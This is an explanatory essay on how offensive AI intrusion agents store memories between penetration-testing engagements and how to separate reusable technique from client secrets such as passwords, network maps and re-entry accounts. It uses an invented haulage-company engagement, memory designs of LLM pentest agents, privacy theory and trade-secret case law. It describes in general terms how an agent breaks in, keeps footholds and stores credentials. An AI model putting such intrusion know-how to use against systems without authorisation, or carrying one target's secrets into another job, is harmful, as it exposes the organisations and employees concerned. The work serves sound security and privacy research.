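# What an intrusion agent may remember between engagements: reusable technique and target secrets

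## What an intrusion agent stores, and when an engagement ends

An offensive agent is an AI system that uses software tools to plan and carry out the steps of an intrusion into computer systems. Security firms can run such agents against clients who request it, and criminals and state services can run them against targets without their consent. The agent may go from one target to the next and still be able to read what it stored at the first. Carryover is the use in one job of something learned in another. Much of it is ordinary professional skill, but the same store may also contain the first target's passwords, a map of its network and a way back in. The problem is how to keep the skill, discard the target's secrets, and handle memories that are both.

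The clearest case is the penetration test, a break-in that a system's owner authorises to find weaknesses before an attacker does. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of testing systems built on language models, puts the price of a thorough test at 2,500 to 50,000 US dollars. It also cites an estimate that about 71% of projects billed by the hour have to fit into one week. A tester with only a week has good reason to learn as much as possible beforehand.

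An engagement is one intrusion job against one client or target, with a stated scope, start and end. Before the work starts, the client and tester agree on rules of engagement, which cover the systems the tester may attack, the methods and hours allowed, whom to call if something breaks, and how to handle any data the tester finds. Without such permission, the same acts are a crime in most countries. An intruder without permission can have engagements too, but sets the limits alone.

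The end of an engagement is harder to date than its start. Testers may stop attacking on a Friday, remove the tools and accounts they planted over the following days, deliver the report a week later and return in two months to check the repairs. For an agent's memory, the relevant date is when permission to use the findings expires. A retest is part of the same engagement if the rules provide for it. Otherwise it is a new engagement and needs new permission.

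### Where the agent holds what it learns

An offensive agent combines a language model, tools (network scanners, a command line, a browser) and a loop that joins them. The model reads a text description of the situation so far and writes the next action. Ordinary software carries out that action against the target and returns the output as text, and the cycle repeats dozens or hundreds of times. Peng and colleagues call this loop "observe-think-act".

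Everything the model reads in one cycle sits in its context window, which has a fixed maximum size. The window's contents are lost when the session closes unless another part of the system has copied them. Session state outside the model includes open connections to machines the agent has entered, downloaded files, and half-finished scripts in a working directory. Operators usually run the tools in a disposable virtual environment, and deleting that environment deletes the session state.

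Long-term memory is anything the agent stores that a later session can read. It may consist of records of events (what the agent did and what came of it), facts (what it found out) or procedures (how to do something). A common form is the vector store, which converts each note into a long list of numbers so that notes with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts a query the same way and returns the notes whose numbers are closest. If nothing restricts the search, an agent working for a new client is therefore most likely to retrieve notes about the past client that most resembles the new one, which may well be a competitor.

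Finally, an agent can store information in its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Peng and colleagues describe developers who train offensive skill into the weights, such as those of the xOffense system, who used worked examples of scanning, exploitation and tool use. If a developer trained on the logs of real engagements, details of the targets could enter the weights along with the skill, and there would be no separate entry to delete.

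PentAGI, an open-source system for automated penetration testing, has unusually explicit documentation of its memory. The developers divide it into layers:

- Working memory holds the current conversation, the goals and the state of the tools.
- Episodic memory holds past commands, their results and "success patterns", meaning approaches that worked.
- Long-term memory holds the vector store, a knowledge base of vulnerabilities and techniques, and a history of which tools and settings have done well.

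The labels are a little misleading. The software automatically writes the results of the agent's actions to the vector database, which makes much of the episodic layer long-term memory too.

One sample entry in the documentation is an observation that a machine at a certain address accepts remote logins and runs a certain version of the login software. Another is the conclusion that the machine is vulnerable, because that version has a known flaw. A third records a successful attack on a login form, with the name of the form field and the input that worked, filed under the type of website. The observation is no use on other targets. The attack on the form would be worth trying on many sites, since nearly every login form has such a field. The conclusion combines an address that belongs to one client with a link between version and flaw that holds everywhere.

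PentAGI labels each entry with the job it came from (a "flow"), the task and subtask within that job, the tool and the time. A search begins in the current subtask, widens to the task and then to the flow if it finds nothing, and returns at most three entries by default. As of April 2026, the documentation listed search across all flows as "planned". PentAGI also has a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the links between them, which is off by default. The graph has entity types for targets and for credentials discovered during testing. It groups everything by flow, and the documentation lists "cross-flow learning" as a future improvement.

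On that account, PentAGI stores nearly everything but carries nothing over between engagements. The front page of the code repository, vxcontrol's *PentAGI*, seems to contradict this. The developers advertise "long-term storage of research results and successful approaches for future use", and in their diagram a new job starts with a query for similar past tasks. The diagram may show a planned design or a different version. In either case, a search filter separates one client's entries from the next client's, and the old entries remain in the database. The design also includes separate stores for logs, traces and model analytics, any of which may hold a second copy.

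Peng and colleagues give no overall count of systems whose memory survives the session, but they name several. AutoAttacker caches subtasks that succeeded and looks up the closest match when a new one arises. VulnBot does much the same with a vector database, xOffense consults past successes after a failure, and RefPentester keeps logs of both successes and failures. The usual criterion for storing something is that it worked, which a stolen password can meet as easily as a technique can.

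These stores are popular, but it is less clear how much they help in practice. Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source systems and two simpler baselines on 22 web-hacking challenges and read the logs by hand. Tinyctfer, one of the 13, often wrote notes but read them back in only two logs. In one, it used them to write a closing summary. In the other, after reading a note, it repeatedly tried the wrong kind of attack. The developers of another system, CHYing, wrote a tool for saving findings but never connected it to any agent. The researchers also cleared each agent's context before every test so that one task would not affect another, which means their scores don't measure how much experience from earlier jobs helps.

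The researchers did test preloaded reference material, and four of the six systems scored higher without it. Cruiser, for example, scored 42 out of 130 with the material and 57 without it. Based on the logs, the researchers attributed most of the harm to retrieved text that did not match the target. Notes on another client's network would fail to match in the same way, so a testing firm has an efficiency reason to keep them out, apart from any duty to the client.

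### Why the agent needs the secrets while the job lasts

The case for memory is much stronger within a single engagement. A password that the agent finds on Monday may open a server on Thursday, but only if the agent still has it. *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba et al., 2026) points out that human testers carry services, credentials and outputs forward from one stage to the next, while language models tend to lose track of them and repeat steps that have already failed. Its "long-term" memory covers the steps of one test and does not extend to the next client. This memory is a deliberately minimal log of each step's number, the command and whether it worked. Even that log is full of target details, since a command normally names the machine it is for.

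Peng and colleagues found similar evidence in the logs they read. H-Pentest condensed its history as soon as it passed 6,400 tokens (word fragments) and lost early clues that it needed later. Its results worsened quickly once the challenges got harder. SickHackShark's developers instead instruct the agent to write a note whenever it discovers a credential or a vulnerability, and the software includes those notes in the model's input at every step. The notes helped it complete a challenge that required exploiting several weaknesses in sequence. The instruction makes sense, but it also means that the agent stores passwords in its notes by design.

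*Context Relay for Long-Running Penetration-Testing Agents*, a paper by Vangeli, Brynielsson and colleagues for a workshop at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, measured how much good notes help an agent. The agent attempted 11 challenges, each a single machine with a real-world vulnerability, knowing only the machine's address. It could issue up to 220 commands, one at a time. In the baseline runs, it worked through each challenge in a single session. In the runs that tested the paper's method, whenever the context passed 30,000 tokens or the agent judged that it had reached a natural break, a separate agent running on the same model compressed the session into a handoff note, and a new agent continued from that note.

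With handoffs, the agent solved four of the 11 challenges (36.4%) in each of two runs, compared with three (27.3%) without them. That is a difference of one challenge per run, with one model, and over the two runs combined each setup solved five different challenges. Handoffs also cut the average token cost per challenge by 32.4%, from $1.02 to $0.69. The savings came from failed attempts. Successful attempts cost more with handoffs ($0.37 compared with $0.27) and took about 20 more steps, because each new agent had to orient itself. The results are preliminary, as Vangeli and colleagues acknowledge.

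The content of the handoff note matters more here than the score. The researchers instruct the agent that writes it to record:

- the current user and privileges
- a map of the systems reached
- open sessions
- the exact steps that led to the foothold, a working means of re-entry such as an implant or an added account
- credentials not yet tried
- the quickest way back to the same position after a reset

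If space runs short, the agent is supposed to cut explanation and keep the raw technical facts. A note that does this successfully is nearly a complete kit for breaking into that target again. It also omits explanation that might be useful to a later client and keeps facts that should be unavailable to them.

### One engagement and what it leaves behind

Marrowby Freight is an invented client, a haulage company with a booking website, an office network and a payroll system. The rules of engagement give the testers ten working days plus the weekend in between. The vehicle-tracking service is excluded because it belongs to a supplier. The testers may add one account for re-entry and may copy only as much personal data as a proof requires.

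On the first day the agent scans the addresses in scope and finds the booking site and a forgotten test copy of it. The scanner reports that the test copy's document converter is up to date, but a second check shows that it is years old and has a published flaw that lets anyone who can upload a file run programs on the server. The agent adapts a public procedure for exploiting that flaw and gets in on day two. A settings file on the server contains the password of a service account, which an administrator had reused on the scheduling server, so the agent can get into that server too.

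The agent spends days four and five on the scheduling software, where it finds a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and that other customers presumably share. The flaw gives it full control of the server, where it adds the permitted account and recovers several more passwords, all built from a depot's name and a year. One of these opens the backup server, and the backups lead to payroll, from which the agent copies five rows as proof. It works through the weekend without triggering any response. On Monday it learns from a message in a shared mailbox that this was because nobody at Marrowby reads security alerts between Friday evening and Monday morning.

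On the tenth day the testers remove the added account and deliver the report. The agent's long-term memory still contains the following.

| No. | Item | Type of record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A victim inventory: the map of Marrowby's network, with every system, account and data store that the agent found or took over | Facts |
| 2 | The service account's password | Fact |
| 3 | The foothold: name, password and location of the added account | Fact |
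| 4 | Five rows of payroll data | Copied data |
| 5 | The hours when nobody reads the alerts | Fact |
| 6 | The pattern behind the administrators' passwords | Fact |
| 7 | The procedure that worked on the document converter, with Marrowby's addresses and file names in it | Procedure |
| 8 | The full route from the test copy to payroll, step by step | Events |
| 9 | The unpublished flaw in the scheduling software | Fact and procedure |
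| 10 | A rule of thumb: look for forgotten test copies, which tend to run older software than the live site | Procedure |
| 11 | A warning that the scanner misreports the converter's version, and a way to double-check | Fact about a tool |

The actual store would be less tidy than the table. The password in item 2 also appears in the output of the command that uncovered it, in every handoff note written after day two, and in the middle of item 8. Item 3 describes an account that no longer exists if the testers removed it properly, but the memory entry would not show whether they did.

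The testing firm would like to keep the tradecraft in this list, the knowledge of how to break in that would help against targets the agent has never seen. It has to delete the engagement secrets, which give access to Marrowby or an advantage against it. A vendor's retention policy may set a date for deleting everything, but the next job can easily start before then. Suppose it starts three weeks later, at another haulage company that runs the same scheduling software, and the agent begins by searching its memory for similar past tasks, as in PentAGI's diagram. The Marrowby engagement will be the closest match. Which of the 11 items should the search be allowed to return?

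## Telling technique from target secrets

Two of Marrowby's 11 items are easy to classify. When the agent starts work at the second haulage company, its search may return the rule of thumb about forgotten test copies (item 10) but must not return the service account's password (item 2). Classifying the other nine requires more exact definitions.

An item counts as tradecraft only if remembering it improves the agent's performance against unseen targets. A trick the model already learned in training adds nothing, however good it is.

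An engagement secret must come from the engagement itself and give an advantage specific to that target. The advantage can be anything that makes a second break-in there more likely, faster or harder to notice. A new way of exploiting widely used software would help against Marrowby, but it isn't Marrowby's secret if it helps just as much against every other company that runs the software.

Some information fits both definitions, which makes it a mixed item. Some fits neither and only takes up space.

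Developers of offensive agents tend to sort memories by type of record instead. Peng and colleagues distinguish knowledge memory from experiential memory. Developers load knowledge memory in advance, such as definitions of vulnerabilities and standard uses of tools, while the agent records experiential memory as it works. Every item on the Marrowby list is experiential, so a firm that kept only knowledge memory would lose them all, including the rule of thumb and the warning about the scanner.

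*AWE* (Jaswal and Baghel, 2026) describes an agent that attacks web applications and whose memory comes closer to separating technique from target secrets. Short-term memory holds the inputs the agent has tried on the current target and what it has inferred about the target's filters, the code that blocks or alters dangerous user input. Long-term memory carries over to other targets and holds ways past filters that have worked, typical signs of particular filters, and the past success rates of different inputs. It could also end up holding a way past a filter that one client wrote for itself, which reveals a lot about that client, whereas a success rate over fifty websites reveals nothing about any one of them.

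### Five tests that almost work

The easiest test is whether an item names a target. Software can search every memory for Marrowby's name, addresses and account names, and withhold whatever matches. This catches the victim inventory (item 1) but misses the pattern behind the administrators' passwords (item 6). "A depot's name and a year" doesn't name Marrowby, but anyone who works out which client the note came from has a short list of passwords to try.

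Searching for names also catches harmless text. MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020), a page in a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, has an entry naming Mexico's government as the victim of a breach. The entry records only that the intruder told an AI coding agent to look for credentials through a web shell, a hidden page for controlling a server remotely. Nothing in it would get a reader into the government's systems. The slides of *Keynote Presentation Differential Privacy and Data Analysis* make a similar point about personal data, warning that hiding names, postcodes and ages does not amount to privacy.

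Another test counts an item as a target secret if it gives access by itself. This correctly includes the service account's password and, while the account exists, the foothold (item 3). But it misses the hours when nobody reads Marrowby's alerts (item 5), which give no access but let an intruder who knows them work undisturbed all weekend. It also wrongly counts a factory-set password printed in a product's manual as a secret of any client that forgot to change it.

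A better test is whether the item helps against unseen targets, because that is the definition of tradecraft. This test correctly identifies the rule of thumb about test copies as tradecraft. But an item can help elsewhere and still be dangerous to the target it came from. The full route from the test copy to payroll (item 8) would teach the agent something about many companies with a neglected server and reused passwords, and it also shows how to reach Marrowby's payroll.

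People can also be wrong about what will help. The reference material that lowered Cruiser's score included example passwords, which look like general knowledge. Peng and colleagues found in the logs that the agent stuck to the patterns in those examples and failed at simple login pages. Without the material, it found the right username and password through its own attempts.

A fourth test is whether the agent could have learned the item without the engagement. This works well for the procedure used on the document converter (item 7), once the agent has removed Marrowby's addresses and file names, because the flaw and the method were already public. But anyone scanning the public internet could also have found the forgotten test copy, and its address is still the first step towards Marrowby's payroll. "Could have learned" can even be stretched to include the password, since a patient enough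 attacker could have guessed it.

A stricter version would require the agent to know no more about Marrowby after the engagement than before it. The keynote slides contain a good argument against such a rule. Suppose an insurer knows that Alice smokes, and a study then shows that smoking is correlated with lung cancer. The insurer may raise Alice's rates. It has learned something about Alice, but only by learning something about smokers, which was the purpose of the study. Similarly, anyone who knows which scheduling software Marrowby runs will learn something about Marrowby from a note on a flaw in that software, even if the note comes from a test of a different company.

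Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for analysing data about people, deals with this by comparing what an analysis reveals with and without one person's data. Alice's rates would have gone up even if she hadn't taken part, so taking part did her no harm. A memory store needs a similar comparison, between what the agent can do to Marrowby with Marrowby's records and what it could do with general experience alone.

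Finally, the firm could go by whether the client agreed to retention. The five payroll rows (item 4) support this approach, because Marrowby let the testers copy them as proof but never agreed to let them stay in a database. Yet Marrowby might let the testers keep the service account's password until next year's test, to save a few days. That consent would change what the firm may do with the password, but the password would still be an engagement secret, and anyone who stole the testers' database could use it to open the server.

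A client's refusal also has limits. Forbidding the testers to keep anything does not turn "look for forgotten test copies" into a fact about the client. The law on human employees has similarly long separated a worker's skill from an employer's trade secrets. Marrowby also cannot consent for everyone. The payroll rows contain private information about five employees, and the flaw in the scheduling software (item 9) affects the maker's other customers.

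### Two scales that defenders built

It might seem that the answer lies in how general an item is, and the security industry already has ways to rank that. The best known is MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that contains the page on unsecured credentials. MITRE is an American non-profit organisation that does research for the government. The levels of ATT&CK, as MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* define them, run from general to specific:

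- A tactic is the reason for an action, such as getting hold of credentials.
- A technique is how the attacker achieves that goal. A sub-technique is a narrower version of it.
- A procedure is the specific way in which an attacker has carried out a technique or sub-technique.

On day two at Marrowby, the agent's tactic was to get credentials, and its technique was to look for carelessly stored ones. A sub-technique would narrow that to passwords left in files. The procedure was to read the settings file on the converter's server, using the access the agent had just gained. None of these levels includes the password. ATT&CK's real entries are like this too. One on the same page records that the hacking group Volt Typhoon obtained credentials stored insecurely on network appliances, but not the credentials themselves.

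A testing firm can therefore have the agent describe what it did at the level of techniques and sub-techniques, which leaves out most target-specific values. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) take the same approach in *MITRE ATT&CK* when they collect information about incidents that the victims never made public. They observe that the techniques can "often" be separated from sensitive or damaging information. This is not always possible because some items mix technique with target secrets.

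MITRE designed ATT&CK's levels to help defenders, not to measure what an attacker may keep. It began the catalogue in 2013 for a research project in which staff imitated intruders on a monitored part of MITRE's own network while colleagues tried to detect them. MITRE judged the project mainly by how well the defenders detected known attacker behaviour. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics. Strom and colleagues explain that they chose a middle level of detail so that defenders could match each action to a way of detecting or preventing it. When they decide whether to add a separate entry for a new behaviour, they consider whether it needs a different method of detection.

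The levels have also been uneven. By 2020 some techniques were very broad and others very narrow, and MITRE added sub-techniques partly to even them out. An item's level is therefore weak evidence of how many targets it would help against, and no evidence of how much disclosing it would harm the target it came from. "Marrowby keeps passwords in unprotected files" is only as specific as a technique, but it tells an intruder where to look. Anyone may have the published procedure for the document converter, even though it specifies the version number.

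The other scale, the Pyramid of Pain by the security researcher David Bianco, ranks the traces attackers leave by how much trouble it causes them when defenders learn to recognise each kind. Hashes, which are short fingerprints of malicious files, are at the bottom, and Cisco explains in its summary of the pyramid that an attacker can replace them easily. IP addresses take slightly more work to replace, followed by domain names, artefacts left on networks and machines, and tools. Tactics, techniques and procedures, the attacker's habits of work, are at the top. Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024) write in *Summiting the Pyramid* that detecting an attacker higher up the pyramid causes the attacker more trouble. Bianco (2014) stated in the subtitle of his talk, *The Pyramid of Pain*, that the purpose was to increase the adversary's cost of operations.

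The pyramid contains the attacker's addresses, not Marrowby's, and it doesn't cover Marrowby's passwords or staff hours. It is therefore not a rule for deleting the addresses and domain names at the bottom and keeping the techniques at the top.

The pyramid's reasoning is more useful when reversed to ask how much trouble the *client* would have changing each thing the agent knows. Marrowby can replace a password in minutes. It can close the gap in weekend cover only by paying someone to work weekends, and its administrators may go on building passwords from depot names until someone stops them. The network layout could stay much the same for years. Some of the items that look least like secrets would therefore be useful to an intruder for longest, and a firm that deletes only passwords would leave those items in the agent's memory.

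### General gain and specific excess

Both definitions at the start of this section are about how much an item helps and against whom, which suggests measuring that help. The two numbers that follow are this reference's own, not an established standard.

General gain is the added chance of success that an item gives the agent against an unseen authorised target. Specific excess is the added chance that it gives against the source target, beyond that general gain. Write *P* for the agent's chance of success, meaning that it reaches the goal set in the rules of engagement within the time allowed, and without being noticed if the client is testing its detection. Then:

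general gain = *P*(unseen target, with item) − *P*(unseen target, without item)

specific excess = *P*(source target, with item) − *P*(source target, without item) − general gain

The chance against an unseen target is an average over many such targets. The table gives invented figures for four Marrowby items, with chances in percent and gains and excesses in percentage points.

| Item | Unseen target, without → with | General gain | Marrowby, without → with | Added chance at Marrowby | Specific excess |
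|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-usage note: the scanner misreports the converter's version (11) | 30 → 36 | 6 | 40 → 47 | 7 | 1 |
| Service account's password (2) | 30 → 30 | 0 | 40 → 85 | 45 | 45 |
| Exploit chain: the full route to payroll (8) | 30 → 42 | 12 | 40 → 95 | 55 | 43 |
| Added account, after its removal (3) | 30 → 30 | 0 | 40 → 40 | 0 | 0 |

The tool-usage note shows why the subtraction is necessary. It would help a second attack on Marrowby by 7 points, but it would help an attack on any other target by 6, just as Alice's insurer would have raised her rates even if she hadn't taken part in the study. Only the remaining point is specific to Marrowby, and with real measurements it could easily be noise.

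The password is the opposite case. The exploit chain has a substantial general gain and a large specific excess, so keeping it whole exposes Marrowby and deleting it whole loses a real lesson. The removed account does nothing for anybody, provided that someone has checked that it is really gone. This gives four cases:

| | Little or no specific excess | Substantial specific excess |
|---|---|---|
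| **Positive general gain** | Keep | Mixed: separate the lesson from the secret, or purge |
| **No general gain, or a negative one** | Discard as useless | Purge |

Purging an item means removing it and everything derived from it that would still reveal it, which takes much more work than discarding one useless entry. The firm also has to choose where "little" ends and "substantial" begins. That choice depends on how badly a second break-in would hurt the client, and the firm cannot calculate it from the numbers.

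An item should be compared on unseen targets that meet its preconditions, because the choice of targets greatly affects the result. Suppose the flaw in the scheduling software adds 60 points wherever the software is in use, and one in twenty of the firm's prospective clients uses it. Among unseen targets that have the software, the general gain is 60 points and the specific excess against Marrowby is zero. Averaged over all prospective clients, the general gain is only 3 points, and the flaw appears to carry a specific excess of 57 points, but only because Marrowby runs the software. That is a separate fact, which belongs in the victim inventory and is removed with it.

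This correction is open to abuse. If the preconditions are "a haulage company with a forgotten test copy, weekend gaps in its monitoring and passwords built from depot names", Marrowby may be the only company that fits, and any secret of Marrowby's would then count as general knowledge. A firm should list only the preconditions the method needs to work, and check that a reasonable number of other companies meet them.

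Measuring items one at a time can also mislead. A password and the name of its account may each add nothing alone, but together they give the agent access to the server. If the password also appears in three handoff notes, deleting one of the four copies changes nothing, so that copy's specific excess appears to be zero. The measurement therefore has to start from an agent with no memories of the engagement and add items back both singly and in groups. If a group has a substantial excess, a zero for one of its members is no reason to keep that member.

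Small effects take many test runs to detect. By a standard sample-size calculation, telling a 36% chance of success from a 30% chance takes about 960 runs with the note and as many without it. Detecting the password's jump from 40% to 85% would take about 15 of each. Testing can therefore identify the dangerous items in relatively few runs, but it needs many more to confirm the modest everyday lessons. Tests against Marrowby would need either its permission, which ends with the engagement, or a replica of its systems.

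The closest thing to a measurement of general gain is Peng and colleagues' comparison of systems with and without reference material. Two systems scored higher with the material: CTFSOLVER (88, against 84 without) and XBow-Comp (77, against 71). The clearest benefit came from ready-made scripts for known flaws, which CTFSOLVER ran against every page it found. But these scores reflect whole collections of material, so they are far too coarse to judge a single note. In practice, a firm would have to estimate most general gains by judgement and reserve its test runs for doubtful items.

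A low score may also reflect the agent more than the item. Peng and colleagues found that Cruiser completed a lookup in its reference material in only nine logs, under 21% of the total. A note that the agent never opens has no measurable effect, whatever it contains. This hardly matters when deciding what to keep, since an unread note is no use, but it matters a great deal when deciding what to purge, because a more capable agent, or a thief with a copy of the database, may read what the present agent ignores. The firm should estimate specific excess for the most capable reader who might plausibly get hold of the store.

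*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) draws a closely parallel distinction for model weights. It splits what a model retains into "unintended memorization", which is information about one particular dataset, and generalisation, which is knowledge of the process that produced the data. It measures the amount of information retained, not how much that information raises the chance of a break-in. On real text, models memorised specifics until they reached their capacity, and only then began to replace them with reusable patterns. If the same holds when firms train agents on logs of past intrusion jobs, a large model trained on a few engagements would have ample capacity to memorise details about the clients.

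The device places the five payroll rows under "discard as useless" because they help against no other company and probably do little for a second attack on Marrowby. Deleting them is right, but uselessness is the wrong reason. The rows endanger five employees, and the chances of breaking in do not measure that danger.

### Where the information may flow

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gives a different account of what is wrong with keeping the payroll rows. She argues that information comes with the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A doctor may share what a patient says about an illness with a specialist but not with the patient's employer, even though the information is the same.

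Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information and rejects the view that it consists in secrecy or in collecting as little as possible. To judge a flow, you have to specify the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality, a legal requirement, or a sale.

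The theory covers personal information, so it has to be extended somewhat to apply to a company's network. For the service account's password, the sender is Marrowby, through its server, the recipient is the testing team, and the subject is Marrowby and, to some extent, the administrator who reused the password. The information type is a credential, and the condition is that the team keeps it confidential and uses it only in this engagement. If the agent reads the password while working for another client, that breaks the condition, however useful the password would be there.

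One might object that nothing has flowed, because the password is still in the same database at the same firm. Nissenbaum has considered a similar difficulty with corporate acquisitions, in which the buyer gets the other company's data even if rules would have forbidden the two to exchange it. She says that her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add the *use* of the information to the list, and that she is increasingly persuaded. Carryover in an agent's memory strongly supports that addition, since the use may change completely while the recipient stays the same.

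She also discusses information that people infer from other information. In an example from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, a priest tells guests at a party that the first person whose confession he heard was a murderer. Later, another guest arrives and mentions having been the first person to confess to him. Neither remark is damaging alone, but together they reveal that the guest is a murderer. A testing firm could expose Marrowby in the same way with a note that "a haulage client" leaves its alerts unread at weekends, if the firm's website names Marrowby as its only haulage client.

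The two accounts can contradict each other. Suppose the maker of Marrowby's backup software gives the testers a confidential description of a weakness in every installation, for this test only. Knowing the weakness adds 20 points against any company that runs the software, including Marrowby. The general gain is 20 and the specific excess is zero, so under the two-number device the agent should keep the description. On Nissenbaum's account, the agent may not use it for the next client, because the maker shared it for one test.

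They can also disagree in the other direction. Marrowby could ask the firm to give its network map and a working password to a second team, which will test the company again in the spring under a new agreement. The map and password have a very large specific excess, so under the device the firm would purge them, even though the client wants this flow.

Nissenbaum's account gives the better answer in both cases. The maker's condition should bind the firm however general the weakness is, and Marrowby is entitled to let the firm use its secrets for a better test. But her account provides no estimate of the damage if the agreed flow goes wrong. The password is just as dangerous in the second team's database as it was in the first team's, so the firm still needs the specific excess to decide how closely to guard it. A sensible policy is to let an item carry over by default only if it has a positive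 general gain and little specific excess, and the terms on which the firm received it allow that. A client's explicit request can override the default for that client's own secrets.

Norms are hard to rely on because people often disagree about them, especially when a practice is new. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms, though she acknowledges that critics may find this naive because powerful people often established them. There are hardly any established norms for an AI agent's memory of past break-ins. Her fallback is to examine the interests of everyone affected, the ethical and political values at stake, and the purpose of the activity. In medicine, patients who expect leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away. Similarly, a client that expects its secrets to turn up in a competitor's test would probably give testers less access and get a worse test.

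Results from personal assistants suggest that telling the agent the norms and relying on it to follow them may not be enough. The CIMemories benchmark gives a language model a stored profile of an invented person and a series of tasks, such as applying for a bank loan. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), each stored fact is labeled for each task, so medical history, for example, counts as inappropriate in a loan application. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites violation rates of up to 69% for leading models on this benchmark. *It Takes Two* (2026) tracked how leakage grows as the memory fills. After 48 tasks, a small model had a leakage rate of about 26%, counting any stored fact that it had ever disclosed inappropriately. The paper's own training method kept the rate below 5%.

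These tests used invented people and everyday tasks, and nobody has shown that the rates would be similar for an offensive agent. But even a 5% leak rate would expose a lot of passwords. It is safer for the firm to decide where each item may be used at the time the agent stores it, and to have ordinary software enforce that decision, than to give the model everything and hope that it doesn't use what it shouldn't.

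## What human testers may keep

Testing firms had to separate skill from client secrets long before they had agents, because human testers also go from one client to the next. Someone who spent ten days inside Marrowby's network may start work at the second haulage company three weeks later. Nobody expects her to forget what she learned about document converters, and nobody would let her bring Marrowby's passwords. It seems natural to treat agents in the same way, and the argument for doing so is short:

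1. When an engagement ends, a human tester may keep the skill gained from it but not the client's secrets.
2. An agent's long-term memory does the same job for the agent as a tester's memory does for the tester.
3. The same line should therefore apply to the agent's memory.

Even if an agent's memory resembles a person's, the conclusion follows only if the reasons for the human rule also apply to agents. The claim about human testers needs checking too, because it understates what the law lets people keep when they leave.

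### What the law lets employees take with them

Most of the relevant cases are about employees who leave for a competitor. In the English case *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, a sales manager left a fresh chicken company and set up a similar business. His contract did not expressly restrict how he could use what he had learned. In the High Court, Goulding J sorted a departing employee's knowledge into three classes. The table adds Marrowby items that might fall into each class if the tester had been Marrowby's employee.

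| Class of information | Duty after leaving | Possible Marrowby example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial, or available from public sources | None | The address of the forgotten test copy |
| Confidential, but bound to stay in the employee's head and become part of their skill | None, unless a contract adds one | The hours when nobody reads the alerts |
| A specific trade secret | Never to use or disclose it, even if learned by heart | The service account's password |

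*Faccenda Chicken Ltd v Fowler* reached the Court of Appeal in December 1985, according to its entry in ICLR's index of law reports. The appeal judges upheld the result. According to Brightmine's *Employment law cases*, the former employees could use what they knew about the company's customers and prices because they had signed no covenant (a contract term that restricts what someone does after leaving). The judges would enforce a covenant only if the employer reasonably needed it to protect a trade secret or to stop former staff from exploiting their personal influence over customers, whereas Goulding J thought an employer could also use one to protect ordinary confidential information.

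*Faccenda* therefore gives only weak support to the claim about human testers. The gap in Marrowby's weekend cover is confidential, but it is also easy to remember, so a former employee might be free to use it in later work. Using it to break into Marrowby would still be a crime. *Faccenda* does not protect the address of the test copy, even though the address is the first step on the route to payroll.

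*Nature of Confidentiality in Information*, a summary of the appeal judgment, says one factor that helps to identify a trade secret is whether the information "can be easily isolated" from what the employee is free to use. A salesman can hardly separate his old employer's prices from his general sense of the market, but a testing firm needs only seconds to isolate a database entry where its agent stored a password. By the judges' reasoning, more of what an agent stores would count as protected than of what the salesmen remembered.

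Panopticon's *The Trade Secrets Regulations and Faccenda Class 2 Information*, a post on a lawyers' blog, calls this old decision "famous but unloved". The post discusses what remains of Goulding J's middle class now that Britain has a statutory definition of trade secrets, taken from EU Directive 2016/943. Article 1(3) of the directive explicitly protects employees by ruling out its use to restrict their mobility. In particular, the directive gives no ground for limiting their use of "experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their employment".

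American law makes a similar division. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "restatements", which are summaries of the law that courts often follow. Under section 42 of its *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), former employees are liable if they use or disclose an employer's trade secrets in breach of confidence. The comments on that section leave them free to compete and to use their general knowledge, skill and experience.

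It is less clear whether testers may keep exceptional skill. FindLaw's *The Cutting Edge of Trade Secret Law* explains that an employer cannot stop someone from using knowledge that others in the industry share. But if the knowledge is superior or unique, the employee's interest in using it conflicts with the employer's interest in the training it paid for. The warning that the scanner misreports the converter's version (item 11) could be such knowledge if no other firm had noticed the problem. The conflict would be between the tester and the testing firm, though, and Marrowby would have little stake in it.

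Trade secret law protects a business from unfair competition, whereas a testing firm's client mainly wants protection from another break-in. The client also isn't the tester's employer, so its protection comes mostly from the contract for the test. Employment cases are still useful because they show how courts distinguish skill from secrets, and how they have long dealt with things that people can't forget.

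### Lists learned by heart

In *Ed Nowogroski Ins., Inc. v. Rucker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Washington directly addressed remembered information. Three salesmen left an insurance agency in 1993, joined a rival and solicited the agency's clients. One of them, Darwin Rieck, testified that he knew his fifty largest clients well enough not to need a list. The trial court treated the written client lists as trade secrets but awarded nothing for those fifty clients, because Rieck had their details in his head. It ordered him to pay $5,969.50 in damages, while a colleague who had done essentially the same thing had to pay $73,306.

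The Supreme Court rejected the distinction, holding that "the form of information, whether written or memorized, is immaterial" as long as the information meets the statute's definition of a trade secret. The judges quoted a treatise's criticism that the opposite rule "places a premium upon good memory and a penalty upon forgetfulness". They also acknowledged that courts elsewhere disagree. Georgia's courts, for example, had protected only tangible lists. Under an older restatement of the law of agency, a former agent could use customer names "retained in his memory" if he had not acquired them in breach of duty.

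*Nowogroski* supports applying one rule to people and agents, since a client's password would be equally off limits in a notebook, a database or a tester's memory. It also shows why the rule for people has to govern use, because the court could make the salesmen pay for soliciting the fifty clients but could not make Rieck forget them.

Whether someone memorised information on purpose may still matter. According to the *Restatement (Third)*, a special effort to memorise customer information before leaving a job can suggest that the information is valuable and hard to get by proper means. In *Faccenda*, the appeal judges said that employees break their duty of good faith if they copy a customer list for later use or deliberately memorise one. Another appeal court referred to the judges' account of that duty in *Roger Bullivant Ltd v Ellis* (1987), a case about a card index.

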